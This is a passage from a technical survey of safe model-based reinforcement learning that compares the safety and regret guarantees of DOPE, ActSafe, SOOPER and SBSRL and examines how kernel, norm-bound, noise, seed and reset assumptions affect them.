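The argument here uses visit counts in place of the information-gain lemma. A kernel that treats all state-action pairs as unrelated has an information gain γ of roughly SA times a logarithm, so √(SAN) corresponds to √(γN).

At first the penalties are so large that no policy passes the test, so DOPE runs the baseline for about S²AT⁴/(d − d_b)² episodes (again leaving out constants and logarithms). One test problem is a video stream with a buffer of up to 20 packets, where the agent may use a fast connection in at most five of the ten steps on average. With 21 states, two actions, d = 5 and d_b = 1, the formula gives about 550,000 episodes. If d_b were 4.5, it would give 64 times as many.

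In the simulation, DOPE didn't break the constraint, and its regret grew linearly with the number of episodes at first, then slowed to a square-root rate. An earlier algorithm, OptPess-LP, has a reward bonus but doesn't choose an optimistic model. It was also safe, but its regret was still growing linearly at the end.

For the cart, a grid with 20 values per coordinate has 160,000 states. With 20 pushes, T = 100 and d − d_b = 1, DOPE's bound falls below the trivial limit of T per episode only after about 5×10¹⁹ episodes.

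### Safety by tossing a coin

DOPE is compared with the best safe policy overall, while ActSafe is compared only with policies it can reach from its seed. The difference arises because DOPE's policies may choose actions at random, which in a finite system is as good as tossing a coin before each episode to decide which of two policies to run.

Suppose T = 10, d = 5 and d_b = 1. The agent could run an untested policy with probability 4/9 and the baseline otherwise. Even if the untested policy cost the maximum of 10 every time, the expected cost would be (4/9)·10 + (5/9)·1 = 5, which is within budget. The agent can therefore try a policy on the far side of a band of unsafe ones without certifying any policy in between.

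This satisfies the definition of safety used throughout, but few designers would accept it for a machine that can break. ActSafe's policies are fixed functions of the state, which rules out the coin flip. A designer who wants to allow random policies but exclude such gambles needs a stricter constraint than one on expected cost.

### A cautious policy that can take over

SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, is designed to achieve √N regret in continuous systems. It starts with a cautious prior policy π_0 that stays within budget under every initially plausible model. Runs have no fixed end and α is the discount factor, as in the derivation of SOOPER's uncertainty penalty.

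At each step, the agent's current policy π_n proposes an action a_t. Let Q_n(s_t, a_t) be the predicted cost of taking this action and following π_0 from then on, including the uncertainty penalty λ‖σ_n‖ at every step. The agent adds this to the discounted cost it has already accrued, and takes the action only if

accrued cost + α^t·Q_n(s_t, a_t) < d.

Otherwise π_0 takes over for the rest of the run. For example, suppose α = 0.9, d = 5, and the agent has accrued a cost of 2.1 in four steps. A push with Q_n = 4.0 brings the total to 4.72, which is below d, so it passes. A push with Q_n = 4.8 brings the total to 5.25, which exceeds d, so π_0 takes over.

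The planner simulates runs using the mean prediction μ_n. A simulated run ends as soon as the rule would hand control to π_0, and the agent then receives the lowest total reward that π_0 could earn from that state under any plausible model. Planning therefore favours avoiding the takeover when the agent can earn more without it. The simulated problem has no cost constraint, so standard reinforcement-learning methods can solve it.

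The planner also adds a bonus proportional to ‖σ_n‖ to each step's reward. This bonus encourages both ordinary exploration and expansion of the safe set, so SOOPER needs no separate exploration phase.

### What the takeover rule guarantees

Let V(s) be the real expected cost of π_0 from state s, and let

M_t = accrued cost before step t + α^t·V(s_t).

This is the expected total cost of the run if π_0 takes over at step t. By the simulation lemma, Q_n is at least the real cost of taking a_t and then following π_0. So if the action passes the test, the average of M_{t+1} over the noise in that step is below d.

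Wendl and colleagues complete the proof by induction. If π_0 takes over at the first step, the run is safe by assumption. If it takes over later, the test passed by the last action already included the cost of π_0. If it never takes over, the accrued cost stays below d. They conclude that every episode has an expected cost of at most d, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The second case has a gap because the test limits the average of M_{t+1} over the noise, but the noise also affects whether π_0 takes over. π_0 takes over when the noise is unfavorable, and M_{t+1} can then be far above d. If the noise is favorable, the accrued cost is still low, and the agent may use the remaining budget to take another risk.

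Suppose d = 1, α = 0.99, and the agent knows the dynamics. Each push earns a reward but has a 10% chance of an accident, in which noise carries the cart past the mark and incurs a one-time cost of 5. The policy π_0 never pushes and brings the cart back at no further cost. Before any accident, the accrued cost is zero and the expected cost of one more push is about 0.5, so every push passes the test and the agent keeps pushing until the first accident. Its expected cost exceeds the budget after three pushes and approaches about 4.5.

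When π_0 takes over, M_t exceeds d by at most the surprise in the preceding step, which is the difference between M_t and its average before that step's noise. For a fixed starting state, the expected cost of a run is therefore at most d plus the average surprise at takeover. If the motion has no noise, the surprise is zero and the rule is safe. If the noise is weak and V has no sudden jumps, the excess over d is small.

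A different way of counting closes the gap. The agent starts a ledger at V(s_0) and, for each of its own actions, adds the amount by which that action raises the expected cost compared with following π_0:

α^t·[Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t)],

where Q is the real cost of taking a_t and then following π_0. It hands over before the ledger would exceed d. Replacing actions one at a time shows that the expected cost of the run equals the average final value of the ledger, which never exceeds d. In the example, two pushes bring the ledger to 0.985, and the agent may not make a third, however lucky it was.

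When the dynamics are unknown, the agent would have to use an upper bound on Q and a lower bound on V. The ledger would then grow with the uncertainty at every step, so the agent would switch to π_0 earlier, and the regret proof would need to account for that.

### Two sources of regret

The regret theorem for SOOPER separates what the agent loses to caution from what it loses to poor planning. Let π̄_n and π̄* be the agent's policy π_n and the optimal policy π*, each run under the takeover rule. Let J̃ be the return in the planning problem and π̃ the best policy there. Wendl and colleagues show that

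J_r(π*, f*) − J_r(π̄_n, f*) ≤ [J_r(π*, f*) − J_r(π̄*, f*)] + [J̃(π̃, f*) − J̃(π_n, f*)].

The first bracket is the reward that the optimal policy would lose if the rule interrupted it. The second is the regret without a safety constraint. As before, optimism and the simulation lemma imply that this regret is at most a multiple of λ times the uncertainty along the run.

For the first bracket, let κ be the smallest amount by which d exceeds the sum of the accrued cost and the real cost of taking one more optimal action and then following π_0. The rule replaces that real cost with a pessimistic estimate, which is too high by at most (2 + λ)λ times the expected uncertainty. So the rule interrupts the optimal policy only if this excess reaches κ, and by Markov's inequality the chance of that is at most the average excess divided by κ. Interruptions therefore become rare as the agent learns and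 its uncertainty falls.

One difficulty remains. If the rule keeps rejecting the optimal action, the agent never takes it and collects no data on it. The proof therefore requires π_0 to add Gaussian noise to its own actions, cut off at the edges of the permitted range, so that it occasionally tries everything. The uncertainty of the optimal action is then at most C times the average uncertainty of π_0's actions, where

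C = p_max·(2πσ_a²)^(d_a/2)·exp(D²/(2σ_a²)).

Here σ_a is the standard deviation of the added noise, d_a the number of action coordinates, D the diameter of the action range, and p_max the largest probability density of the optimal policy. For one action coordinate between −1 and 1 and p_max = 1, C is about 3,700 if σ_a = 0.5 and about 10⁸⁶ if σ_a = 0.1.

Together, the two brackets are at most

(3λ² + 4λ + 3η² + 3η) × the expected uncertainty along the agent's run,

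where η contains C/κ and three factors of λ. Two of them come from the pessimistic estimate and one from translating real runs into simulated ones. By the information-gain lemma and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the uncertainties over N episodes add up to at most a multiple of √(ΓN). Here Γ is the maximum information gain from about N log N observations, because episodes grow longer over time. For α = 0.99, episode 1,000 lasts 687 steps, which is long enough for the rest of the run to count for only a thousandth.

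Since λ grows like β and β like √Γ, the term η² grows like Γ³. This gives the theorem

R(N) ≤ O(Γ^(7/2)·√N).

(The last step of the printed proof has η growing like β instead of β³, which would give an exponent of 3/2. The definition of η and a later appendix both support β³.)

The exponent of Γ can be lower. The η² arises when the proof converts the uncertainty of simulated runs into that of real ones, but the simulation lemma requires only a factor of order λ for this step. Using λ there replaces η² with ηλ, which grows like Γ², so the bound becomes Γ^(5/2)·√N and is linear in C instead of quadratic.

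Neither bound is informative for the early episodes. If Γ is 13, about its value for the simpler cart after 100 episodes, and all constants equal 1, then Γ^(7/2)·√N exceeds N until about 63 million episodes.

### The demand on the prior policy

The regret theorem assumes that, from every state, π_0 incurs no more cost than the optimal policy. This must hold even in states that π_0 would never enter by itself, so the assumption is stronger than it sounds. It sounds mild because the optimal policy uses budget to earn reward and a cautious policy doesn't.

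A π_0 that hardly uses the motor has zero cost from rest. But if the cart is moving fast towards a mark, the optimal policy brakes and might incur a cost of 0.2, while π_0 lets the cart roll on and incurs 3. With a budget of 0.75, the rule blocks any push that would bring the cart into such a state, even if the agent knows the dynamics perfectly. If swinging the pole up requires moving fast near the marks, the agent never learns to do it. A π_0 that brakes hard would allow the swing-up.

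Wendl and colleagues acknowledge that without this condition SOOPER converges only to the best policy safely reachable with the given π_0. The policy with the lowest possible cost from every state meets the condition most reliably, but finding it requires knowing the dynamics. An agent could retrain π_0 on its improved model between episodes, but the theorem covers only a fixed π_0.

The proof also requires κ to be positive in every possible run. Wendl and colleagues derive this from the assumption that the optimal policy's expected cost is strictly below d, but that assumption constrains only the average over runs. The earlier policy costs 7.5 in one run out of ten and averages 0.75. This is below d = 0.8, but the rule still interrupts the policy in the runs that cost 7.5, however good the model is.

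Under Gaussian noise, every policy has some such runs if the noise can push the system into sufficiently costly states. If the rule interrupts a fraction q of the optimal policy's runs even with a perfect model, the regret bound needs an extra term proportional to qN. This term has little effect if q is tiny, but it eventually makes the bound grow faster than √N.

### Checking a finite number of models

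SBSRL, the algorithm of Vignola and colleagues, returns to episodes of T steps and, like ActSafe, certifies whole policies before running them. It draws M random models from the GP before learning starts, clips them to the confidence sets after each episode, and checks a policy's cost in each one, whereas ActSafe has to find the worst model in an infinite confidence set.

The check works if at least one of the sampled models is close to f*. Suppose that one of them differs from f* by at most ζ in every coordinate and at every input. By the simulation lemma, a policy's costs in that model and in the real system differ by at most

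Δ_ζ = ζ·√d_x·T²·C_max/σ_w.

The agent doesn't know which sampled model is close to the true dynamics, so it requires J_c(π, f^m) ≤ d − Δ_ζ for every sampled model f^m. The close model stays close after clipping. The real cost is then at most d. This guarantee holds for all episodes simultaneously with probability at least 1 − 2δ, because either the confidence sets or the sampling can fail.

Such a policy exists from the start, because Vignola and colleagues choose ζ small enough that Δ_ζ is below the safety margin of their initial policy.

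### How many models the agent has to draw

The number M follows from the chance that one random model is close to f*. For a single coordinate, the chance that a function drawn from the GP stays within ζ of the prior model everywhere is exp(−φ(ζ)), where φ is called the small-ball exponent. The function f* may differ from the prior model by a function of norm up to B, which lowers the chance by a factor of at most exp(B²/2). All d_x coordinates have to be close at once, so one draw succeeds with probability at least

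p = exp(−d_x·(B²/2 + φ(ζ))).

All M draws fail with probability at most (1 − p)^M. This is no larger than δ if

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

For B = 2, two state coordinates, φ = 3 and δ = 0.05, p is e^(−10) ≈ 0.000045, and the agent needs about 66,000 models. It needs 1.5 billion for the cart's four coordinates, and 11 billion for two coordinates with B = 4.

An exponent of 3 is also optimistic. For the linear kernel with three-dimensional inputs (two dimensions for the state and one for the action) of norm at most 1, φ = 3 corresponds to ζ ≈ 0.6. With T = 10, C_max = 1 and σ_w = 0.1, this gives a Δ_ζ of about 840, although no episode can cost more than 10. Bringing Δ_ζ down to 1 requires the sampled model to match f* to within 0.0007 at every input, which raises the exponent to 23 and M to about 2×10²².

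Vignola and colleagues describe their model count as a conservative worst-case bound, and they use 30 models in their GP experiments. They also discuss drawing new models from the updated GP in each episode. This could reduce the number of models needed because the updated GP concentrates around f*, but the permitted failure probability must then be spread over all episodes.

### Exploration as a constraint

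SBSRL doesn't add a bonus for exploration. Among the policies that pass the safety check, it runs the one with the highest predicted reward, subject to a minimum on the uncertainty along the simulated run:

E Σ ‖σ_n(z_t)‖ ≥ εσ_w/(2G·T·β_n),

where G is the larger of C_max and R_max. With T = 10, σ_w = 0.1, β_n = 3, G = 1 and ε = 1, the minimum is 0.0017 for the entire run. In early episodes almost any policy meets it, so the agent can simply pursue reward. Later, the constraint excludes policies that the agent already knows well.

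When no certified policy meets the minimum, the agent stops exploring and returns the most rewarding certified policy. By the simulation lemma, every certified policy's predicted reward is then within ε/2 of its real reward, and its real cost is within ε of its cost in any sampled model.

The time until this happens follows from the same kind of count as for ActSafe. Each episode before termination has a simulated uncertainty of at least the minimum. The real expected uncertainty can be smaller by a factor of order Tβ_n, again by the simulation lemma. The total over n episodes is at most of order T√(nγ_{nT}), including the correction for passing from actual to expected runs. Solving for n gives T⁶β⁴γ_{nT}/ε², up to constants. Since β² grows like γ_{nT}, the agent must have stopped by the first n with

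n ≥ C·γ_{nT}³/ε²,

where C collects the constants and the horizon.

The powers of T, β and ε are the same as in ActSafe's theorem, but the number of expansions no longer appears. The proof sums the uncertainty once over the whole run and deals with expansion only at the end. In the earlier linear-kernel example, where ActSafe's condition held after about 6×10¹⁷ episodes, the printed bound for SBSRL gives about 2×10¹⁷.

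The safe set has grown enough by then because it contains every policy that can be reached from an initially safe policy along a continuous path on which the real cost stays at or below d − ξ, where ξ is larger than ε + Δ_ζ. Suppose such a path left the certified set. It would then contain two almost identical policies, one certified and one not. The certified policy's uncertainty is below the minimum, so the other's is nearly as low. The uncertified policy's cost in every sampled model is therefore within about ε of its real cost, and so below d − Δ_ζ. But then it passes the check and is certified, which is a contradiction.

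The final policy's reward is therefore within ε of the reward of the best policy on any such path. This proof covers an agent that certifies policies directly by their own predicted cost. ActSafe's practical version also certifies policies this way, but it has no matching theorem.

The exploration constraint doesn't guarantee reward during learning. The agent cannot run an excellent policy it already knows well while some other certified policy is still uncertain enough, even if every such uncertain policy earns nothing. Vignola and colleagues therefore bound only simple regret. Typical behaviour can be better. In their pendulum task, SBSRL approached the optimal reward faster than two versions of ActSafe that first explored for three and five episodes.

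### The four guarantees side by side

All four algorithms are designed to keep the expected cost within d in every episode. The rates omit logarithmic factors and, except in DOPE's rate, the dependence on the horizon.

| | ActSafe | DOPE | SOOPER | SBSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Continuous, T steps | Finite, T steps | Continuous, discounted | Continuous, T steps |
| Stated probability of safety | 1 − δ | 1 − 5δ | 1 − δ, but the takeover rule can exceed d | 1 − 2δ |
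| Prior knowledge | Norm bound, Lipschitz constants, safe seed | Baseline policy and its cost | Norm bound, Lipschitz constants, safe policy no costlier than the optimum from any state | Rough model with an error bound, policy with a safety margin |
| Compared with | Best policy after H expansions | Best safe policy | Best policy strictly within budget | Best policy on a safe path from the seed |
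| Regret | Simple | Cumulative | Cumulative | Simple |
| Rate | ε after γ³/ε² episodes | S·T³·√(AN)/(d − d_b) | Γ^(7/2)·√N | ε after γ_{nT}³/ε² episodes |

If the designer chooses ε to suit N, a simple-regret guarantee still implies a cumulative-regret guarantee of order γN^(2/3), for SBSRL as well as ActSafe. SOOPER's bound grows more slowly with N but depends on a much higher power of the information gain. If the gain is 10 in both bounds and all other constants are equal, SOOPER's bound becomes smaller only after 10¹⁵ episodes, or 10⁹ if the exponent on the gain is 5/2. For continuous systems, the proofs therefore show that earning reward while exploring eventually helps, but they don't show that it does so within a realistic number of episodes.

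## Which assumptions do the guarantees need, and what happens when one fails?

The guarantees for ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL rest on assumptions that a designer often can't verify. If one fails, the consequence depends on which part of the proof uses it. The agent may exceed its safety budget, or it may stay safe but never find a good policy.

| Assumption | Safety depends on it | Near-optimality depends on it |
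|---|---|---|
| Correct kernel and norm bound B | yes | yes |
| Slowly growing information gain | no | yes |
| Noise of a known kind and size, fully observed state | yes | yes |
| Safe seed | yes | yes |
| Path of safe policies from the seed | no | yes |
| Exact search for the worst model | yes | yes |
| Exact search for the best policy | no | yes |
| Reset after every episode | yes | yes |

### The norm bound

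Every safety proof starts from the claim that f* lies in the confidence set. The norm bound B is part of the confidence width β_n. If B is too small, f* may lie outside the set, and the worst model the agent considers may be less dangerous than the real system.

For the simpler cart after ten episodes, B = 2 gave β_n = 7.4. If the true norm is 10, β_n should be 15.4, so the agent's band is about half the correct width. The mistake is larger where the agent has no data. For an input of length 1, it assumes f* lies between −2 and 2, when the true range is −10 to 10.

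Data can show that a value of B is too small, but not that it is large enough. For example, accurate measurements of 1 and −1 at two inputs with similarity 0.9 would rule out B = 2. But no finite set of measurements rules out a narrow spike between the measured inputs, and such a spike can make the norm arbitrarily large.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found none that turns realistic prior knowledge into a number. For many kernels, the norm is an integral over the function's frequencies that gives more weight to high ones. An engineer who knows a cart's mass and friction to within 10% still can't calculate that integral. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that as long as safety relies on a bound on the norm, nobody can currently ensure that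 algorithms like SafeOpt are safe in practice.

Fiedler and colleagues also measured the effect of a wrong width on SafeOpt, which tries one setting at a time. They generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with a norm of exactly 10, and ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each, with 20 measurements per run. They compared a fixed multiplier of β = 2, which is common in published implementations, with the proper formula at δ = 0.01 and three values of B. The last column of the table shows their algorithm, LoSBO, which doesn't use B for safety.

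| | β = 2 | B = 2.5 | B = 10 (true) | B = 20 | LoSBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs, all functions | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe runs, worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs that never got started | 1.93% | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% | 0.02% |
| Final performance | 88.75% | 88.76% | 82.45% | 76.69% | 90.90% |

With B = 2.5, the average failure rate over all functions is below the permitted 1%, so a designer who tested only the average would miss the problem. But the guarantee is meant to hold for each function separately, and for the worst one it fails in more than one run in eight. Setting B to twice the true norm is safe but leaves the agent stuck at its seed in two thirds of the runs.

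### Estimating the bound, or doing without it

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates B from the data. The algorithm draws 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, computes their norms, discards some of the largest (up to about 78 with the paper's settings) and uses the largest remaining norm as B. The theorem then guarantees, with 99% confidence, that B is large enough with a probability of at least 90%. In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimate was too small for two of them.

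The theorem assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues concede that this amounts to being able to sample from the distribution that produced the true function. The designer has to choose how to generate the random functions instead of guessing B. In their experiments, a function on the full range is a sum of 500 copies of the kernel with weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Before any data arrive, such functions have a root-mean-square norm of about 13, well above every norm in the test. If the true function had a norm of 100, the initial norm estimate from the same settings would be far too low.

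The algorithm also uses separate bounds for small regions around the measurements, because the norm over the whole range can be needlessly large. Suppose a system moves by p′ = a·p, where a is the setting being tuned. At a = 0.9999, p shrinks toward zero, while at a = 1.0001 it grows without limit, so performance changes abruptly. Most of the norm then comes from unsafe settings that the agent will never try. With local bounds, the algorithm tuned the controller of a real pendulum in 30 experiments, none of which were unsafe.

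LoSBO removes B from the safety test altogether. The designer supplies a Lipschitz constant L and a bound E on the size of the noise. After measuring y at a setting x, the agent certifies x′ if

y − E − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ h.

The true value at x is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L‖x − x′‖ between x and x′, so the certified setting is safe with certainty. The GP is now used only to choose where to measure next, so a bad kernel or a multiplier of 2 can waste measurements but can't cause an unsafe one.

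Tokmak and colleagues object that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as a norm. Fiedler and colleagues reply in effect that an engineer can judge a limit on how fast performance changes, because it has a physical meaning. They have no proof that their method, LoSBO, explores far enough, and they suspect that it sometimes doesn't. LoSBO also needs bounded noise, which excludes the Gaussian noise in the episodic theorems.

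### The wrong kernel

For the squared-exponential kernel, every function with finite norm at one length ℓ also has finite norm at any shorter ℓ, but not always at a longer one. If a designer overestimates ℓ, f* may therefore have infinite norm, and then no B is large enough.

Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt with Matérn kernels whose length scale was four times too long. They report that 12.57% of all runs were unsafe, but only 9.43% of runs on the worst function. These figures contradict each other, since an average can't exceed the maximum, but both are far above the permitted 1%. Using the wrong kernel family with the right length scale made little difference to performance.

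Accurate predictions don't prove that the kernel is right. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026) fitted several kernels to a system whose unknown part was the square of a velocity. The squared-exponential kernels explained about 91% of the variance, but their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 34% of the time. A Matérn kernel with smoothness 5/2 predicted less accurately, but its intervals contained the true value 74.5% of the time.

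One remedy for intervals that are too narrow is to increase σ until they cover 95% of a held-out data set. This corrects the intervals near data like those in the held-out set. A safe agent also needs valid intervals at inputs just beyond its data, and no held-out set from the safe region covers those. Practitioners also often refit the kernel's lengthscale as data arrive, but the proof of the confidence width assumes a fixed kernel.

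### How smooth the dynamics must be

The sample-complexity theorems for ActSafe and SBSRL need γ³ to grow more slowly than the number of episodes N. For a Matérn kernel, γ grows like N^(m/(2ν+m)), so the condition is

3m/(2ν + m) < 1, which means ν > m.

SOOPER's regret bound, Γ^(7/2)·√N, grows more slowly than N only if Γ⁷ does. This requires 7m/(2ν + m) < 1, which simplifies to ν > 3m. The sharper exponent of 5/2 would lower the threshold to ν > 2m. SafeOpt's bound contains only β²γ and needs ν > m/2.

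| | Power of γ that must grow more slowly than N | Matérn kernels | Cart, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | γ² | ν > m/2 | ν > 2.5 |
| ActSafe, SBSRL | γ³ | ν > m | ν > 5 |
| SOOPER | Γ⁷ | ν > 3m | ν > 15 |

With five inputs, the popular smoothness choice ν = 5/2 fails all three conditions, though it misses SafeOpt's only narrowly. In this case γ grows like √N, so γ³ grows like N^1.5 and SOOPER's bound grows like N^2.25.

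Choosing a larger ν isn't enough, because f* must then be smoother to have a finite norm. Functions with a finite Matérn norm have roughly ν + m/2 derivatives with finite mean square. For the cart, this means 5 derivatives at ν = 5/2, more than 7.5 to meet ActSafe's threshold, and more than 17.5 to meet SOOPER's. Dry friction reverses direction with the velocity, which creates kinks in the dynamics that rule out a finite norm under any of these kernels.

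The squared-exponential kernel satisfies every condition in the table because its information gain grows only as a power of ln N. But it requires f* to be smoother than any Matérn kernel does. For five inputs, γ³ is of order (ln N)^18. With a constant of 1, this exceeds N until N is about 10³⁴.

Prior knowledge can reduce m. On a uniform track, the cart's position doesn't affect how its state changes, so if the prior model adds the change to the old position, the GP needs only four inputs. The thresholds fall to 4 and 12, still well above 5/2. If the confidence width didn't grow with γ, every Matérn kernel would satisfy the condition for ActSafe and SBSRL, but whether such a width exists is still an open question.

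Below the threshold, fast-growing information gain removes only the guarantee that the agent will eventually stop. The safety guarantees still hold, because neither algorithm's safety proof uses the growth rate. If SBSRL does stop, its final policy is still near-optimal, because that follows from the stopping rule alone.

### Noise and sensors

In the proofs, the confidence width depends on the noise's tail constant R, and the simulation lemma requires Gaussian noise in every coordinate.

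An agent can estimate the standard deviation of the noise from its own data, but the estimate can be well below the R that the tail condition requires. Suppose the noise normally has a standard deviation of 0.1, and once in 1,000 steps something knocks the cart two units to one side. The standard deviation rises only to 0.12, but R must be at least 0.49 for the tail condition to hold. A designer who sets R = 0.12 therefore makes the noise part of the band about four times too narrow. Also, the agent can measure the noise only in states it has visited, and the noise may be larger at speeds it hasn't tried.

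An agent that could find the worst model exactly would need only a valid confidence set to certify a policy, not Gaussian noise. SBSRL's safety margin and SOOPER's penalty both come from the simulation lemma, so their safety proofs rely on Gaussian noise. Vignola and colleagues could replace the Gaussian assumption with light-tailed noise and Lipschitz assumptions, but that would introduce the exponential growth with the horizon described earlier.

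All the episodic theorems also assume that the agent observes the state exactly. Suppose the next position is p plus noise, and the agent's past positions have a standard deviation of 0.1. If its position sensor has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best linear fit to the recorded data has a slope of

0.1² / (0.1² + 0.05²) = 0.8

instead of 1. The agent concludes that the cart drifts towards the middle by itself. More data don't help, because the band shrinks around the wrong value, and at p = 0.5 the agent becomes certain of a next position near 0.4.

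Tonini and colleagues allow the state to be estimated if the error has a known bound, which they add to the safety margin. That part of the margin doesn't shrink as the agent learns. The state can also be made up of several past measurements. For a remote-controlled race car with delays in its motors and cameras, Vignola and colleagues combined the last five measurements into an observation of 45 numbers. They used neural networks for this task. A GP would have at least 46 inputs, and if it used a Matérn kernel, their theorem would require a smoothness above 46.

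### A seed and a path

The induction in ActSafe's safety proof starts with the seed policies. If a seed policy is unsafe, the first episode may be unsafe too, and so may every policy that the agent certifies as a neighbour of that seed. An unsafe seed does less harm under direct certification, as in SBSRL, because the agent checks each policy against the model instead of comparing it with another policy.

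A designer can check SBSRL's seed condition before the agent moves, because it concerns all systems within B·√k(z, z) of the prior model, and this set doesn't depend on the unknown dynamics. But the check is hard to pass. If B = 2 and k(z, z) = 1, the set includes a system that moves the cart two units further than predicted in a single step. From the middle of the track, that incurs a cost of 1.5, which is twice the budget, so no policy passes. The prior model's error must be small compared with the distance to the marks, so the designer has to choose a smaller B or a kernel with smaller values, and justify that choice as a claim about the real cart.

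In the race-car experiment, the prior knowledge came from recorded drives of the real car. The agent's safety in its first episode therefore depends on someone having already driven the car without serious damage, and on those drives covering the situations the car encounters under the first policy.

The assumption that a safe path connects the seed to the best policy matters only for the final reward. The designer can't check it in advance, because the unknown dynamics determine whether the safe policies form one connected region or several. If the best policy lies in a separate region, the agent finishes normally and returns the best policy in its own region. Vignola and colleagues note that separate regions can merge with a smaller safety margin. This requires higher accuracy (a smaller ε), and the number of episodes needed grows at least like 1/ε².

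Richer classes of policies can also close gaps between safe policies. If the agent may toss a coin between two safe policies before each episode, all safe policies are connected. However, such mixtures also permit the gambles described for DOPE. SOOPER relies on its condition on the cautious policy's cost from every state, rather than on a path between safe policies.

### Solving the planning problem exactly

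The theorems assume that the agent can always find the true optimum when it plans. Errors in finding the worst model have different consequences from errors in finding the best policy.

ActSafe's agent certifies a policy only if the policy's highest cost under any plausible model is within the budget. If the search for that maximum stops early, it underestimates the worst case. With a budget of 0.75, for example, the agent would wrongly certify a policy whose true worst case is 0.9 if the search found only 0.7. SOOPER's penalty and SBSRL's finite list of models both avoid this search.

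Even for one policy in one model, the agent can only estimate the expected cost by averaging simulated runs. If the cost of a run lies between 0 and 10, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% probability that the average of about 15,000 runs underestimates the expected cost by at most 0.1. If the agent picks the best of 1,000 policies, it tends to favour those whose costs it has underestimated. For the guarantee to hold for all 1,000 at once, it needs about 50,000 runs of each. This is practical in a fast simulator, but the agent must also include the 0.1 in its safety margin.

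SBSRL adds a difficulty because a computer can't store an entire random function from a GP. Vignola and colleagues describe an exact alternative that generates values only where the simulation needs them. It conditions each new value on all earlier values of the same function, treating them as noise-free measurements. For 15,000 runs of ten steps, or 150,000 inputs, standard GP formulas take about 10¹⁵ operations per coordinate of each sampled model. Approximating the function by a sum of random waves takes much less computation, but the theorem doesn't cover the approximation error.

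A poor search for the best policy slows learning, but it can't make the agent unsafe, provided that the agent checks the policy it finds. If ActSafe's planner always reaches at least a fraction q of the best exploration score, the bound on the remaining uncertainty grows by a factor of 1/q and the required number of episodes by 1/q². A planner that reaches only half the best score therefore needs four times as many episodes. Standard planners can get stuck in a local optimum, so they don't guarantee any such fraction.

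SBSRL is more sensitive here because it stops when the planner finds no certified policy that meets the minimum uncertainty. If such a policy exists but the planner fails to find it, the agent stops too early. Its final policy is still safe, but it may be far from the best one, and the agent's records contain no sign of this.

### Learning without resets

A certified policy is safe on average over the usual starting states. If nobody resets the cart, the next run may begin at p = 0.45 with the cart moving towards the mark, and a certificate for runs that start in the middle gives no guarantee for that run. The reset also lets the agent choose again among all its certified policies. Vignola et al. and Wendl et al. both leave learning without resets to future work.

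Model predictive control is one way to do this. The agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again from the state it has reached. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) adds a second plan that shares the first action and leads back to a known safe region, where a backup controller keeps the system within its limits forever. The agent acts only if the return plan works for every next state that is plausible under its GP. If it can't find a new return plan at the next step, it follows the rest of the old one.

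For the cart, each push must leave enough room to brake before the mark. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the system then stays within its limits at every step, however long it runs. Koller and colleagues prefer this to a limit on expected cost, which allows rare but very large violations. Their guarantee requires noise-free motion, a known bound on the norm of the model error, and the backup controller. Their scheme doesn't guarantee that the agent learns enough to perform well.

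The return plan has to contain all plausible paths, which spread out with every step. Tonini and colleagues avoid the spread by checking one step at a time. They start with a linear model and a controller that stabilises it, and require a Lyapunov function to decrease in the next step for every plausible model error. The agent can find an action that meets this requirement by solving a small convex problem. The optimisation may relax the requirement when no action satisfies it, and the guarantee doesn't cover those steps.

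Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, prove that such an agent can also explore completely, if it knows the dynamics and has to learn only where the obstacles are. A safety function describes the obstacles, and the agent measures it with noise. It may travel to any certified state that it can reach safely and leave again for the safe region. Earlier proofs made the agent measure where the confidence band is widest, which may be a long drive away. Here any reachable state with a band at least ε wide will do. Each such measurement uses up part of the total that the information-gain lemma allows, so there can be at most

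C_1·β²γ/ε²

of them, with the same C_1 as in SafeOpt's original bound. Unlike that bound, this one doesn't contain the number of settings or states.

If the dynamics are also unknown, the agent can't be sure of reaching the state it wants to measure. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* solves this problem with a plan that is safe under every plausible model and reaches an informative state under at least one of them. If the real system follows that model's prediction, the agent gets the measurement it wanted. Otherwise, it learns from the model's error along the way.

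The information from such a departure can be small. Let w be the width of the confidence band, and suppose that w ≥ ε at the intended state, h steps ahead. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the real system under the plan and L_w that of w. If w is at most η along the real path, then without noise the two paths are at most η·S apart after h steps, where S is the sum of (L + L_w)^i for i from 0 to h − 1. The width at the state actually reached is then at least ε − L_w·η·S. This can't exceed η, so

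η ≥ ε/(1 + L_w·S).

For L = 1 and L_w = 0.5, the agent is guaranteed a width of only ε/58 after ten steps and ε/3,325 after twenty. The required number of measurements scales with the inverse square of the width, so it rises by factors of about 3,300 and 11 million, respectively. This growth is exponential in the planning horizon, as in the Lipschitz version of the simulation lemma.

Noise also separates the two paths, but this isn't evidence of an error in the model. The noise must therefore have a known bound, and the designer can't set ε below a level proportional to that bound. The method also requires a known B for each coordinate, Lipschitz continuous policies, and a safe region in which the agent can steer from any state to any other.

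After finitely many measurements, the agent can certify every plan that keeps a margin of ε on the real system and is connected to its early safe plans. The reward guarantee covers only plans of a fixed length that end in the safe region. If swinging up the pole and returning to that region takes longer, the guarantee doesn't cover the swing-up.

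## How much of the guarantee survives in the algorithms that are run?

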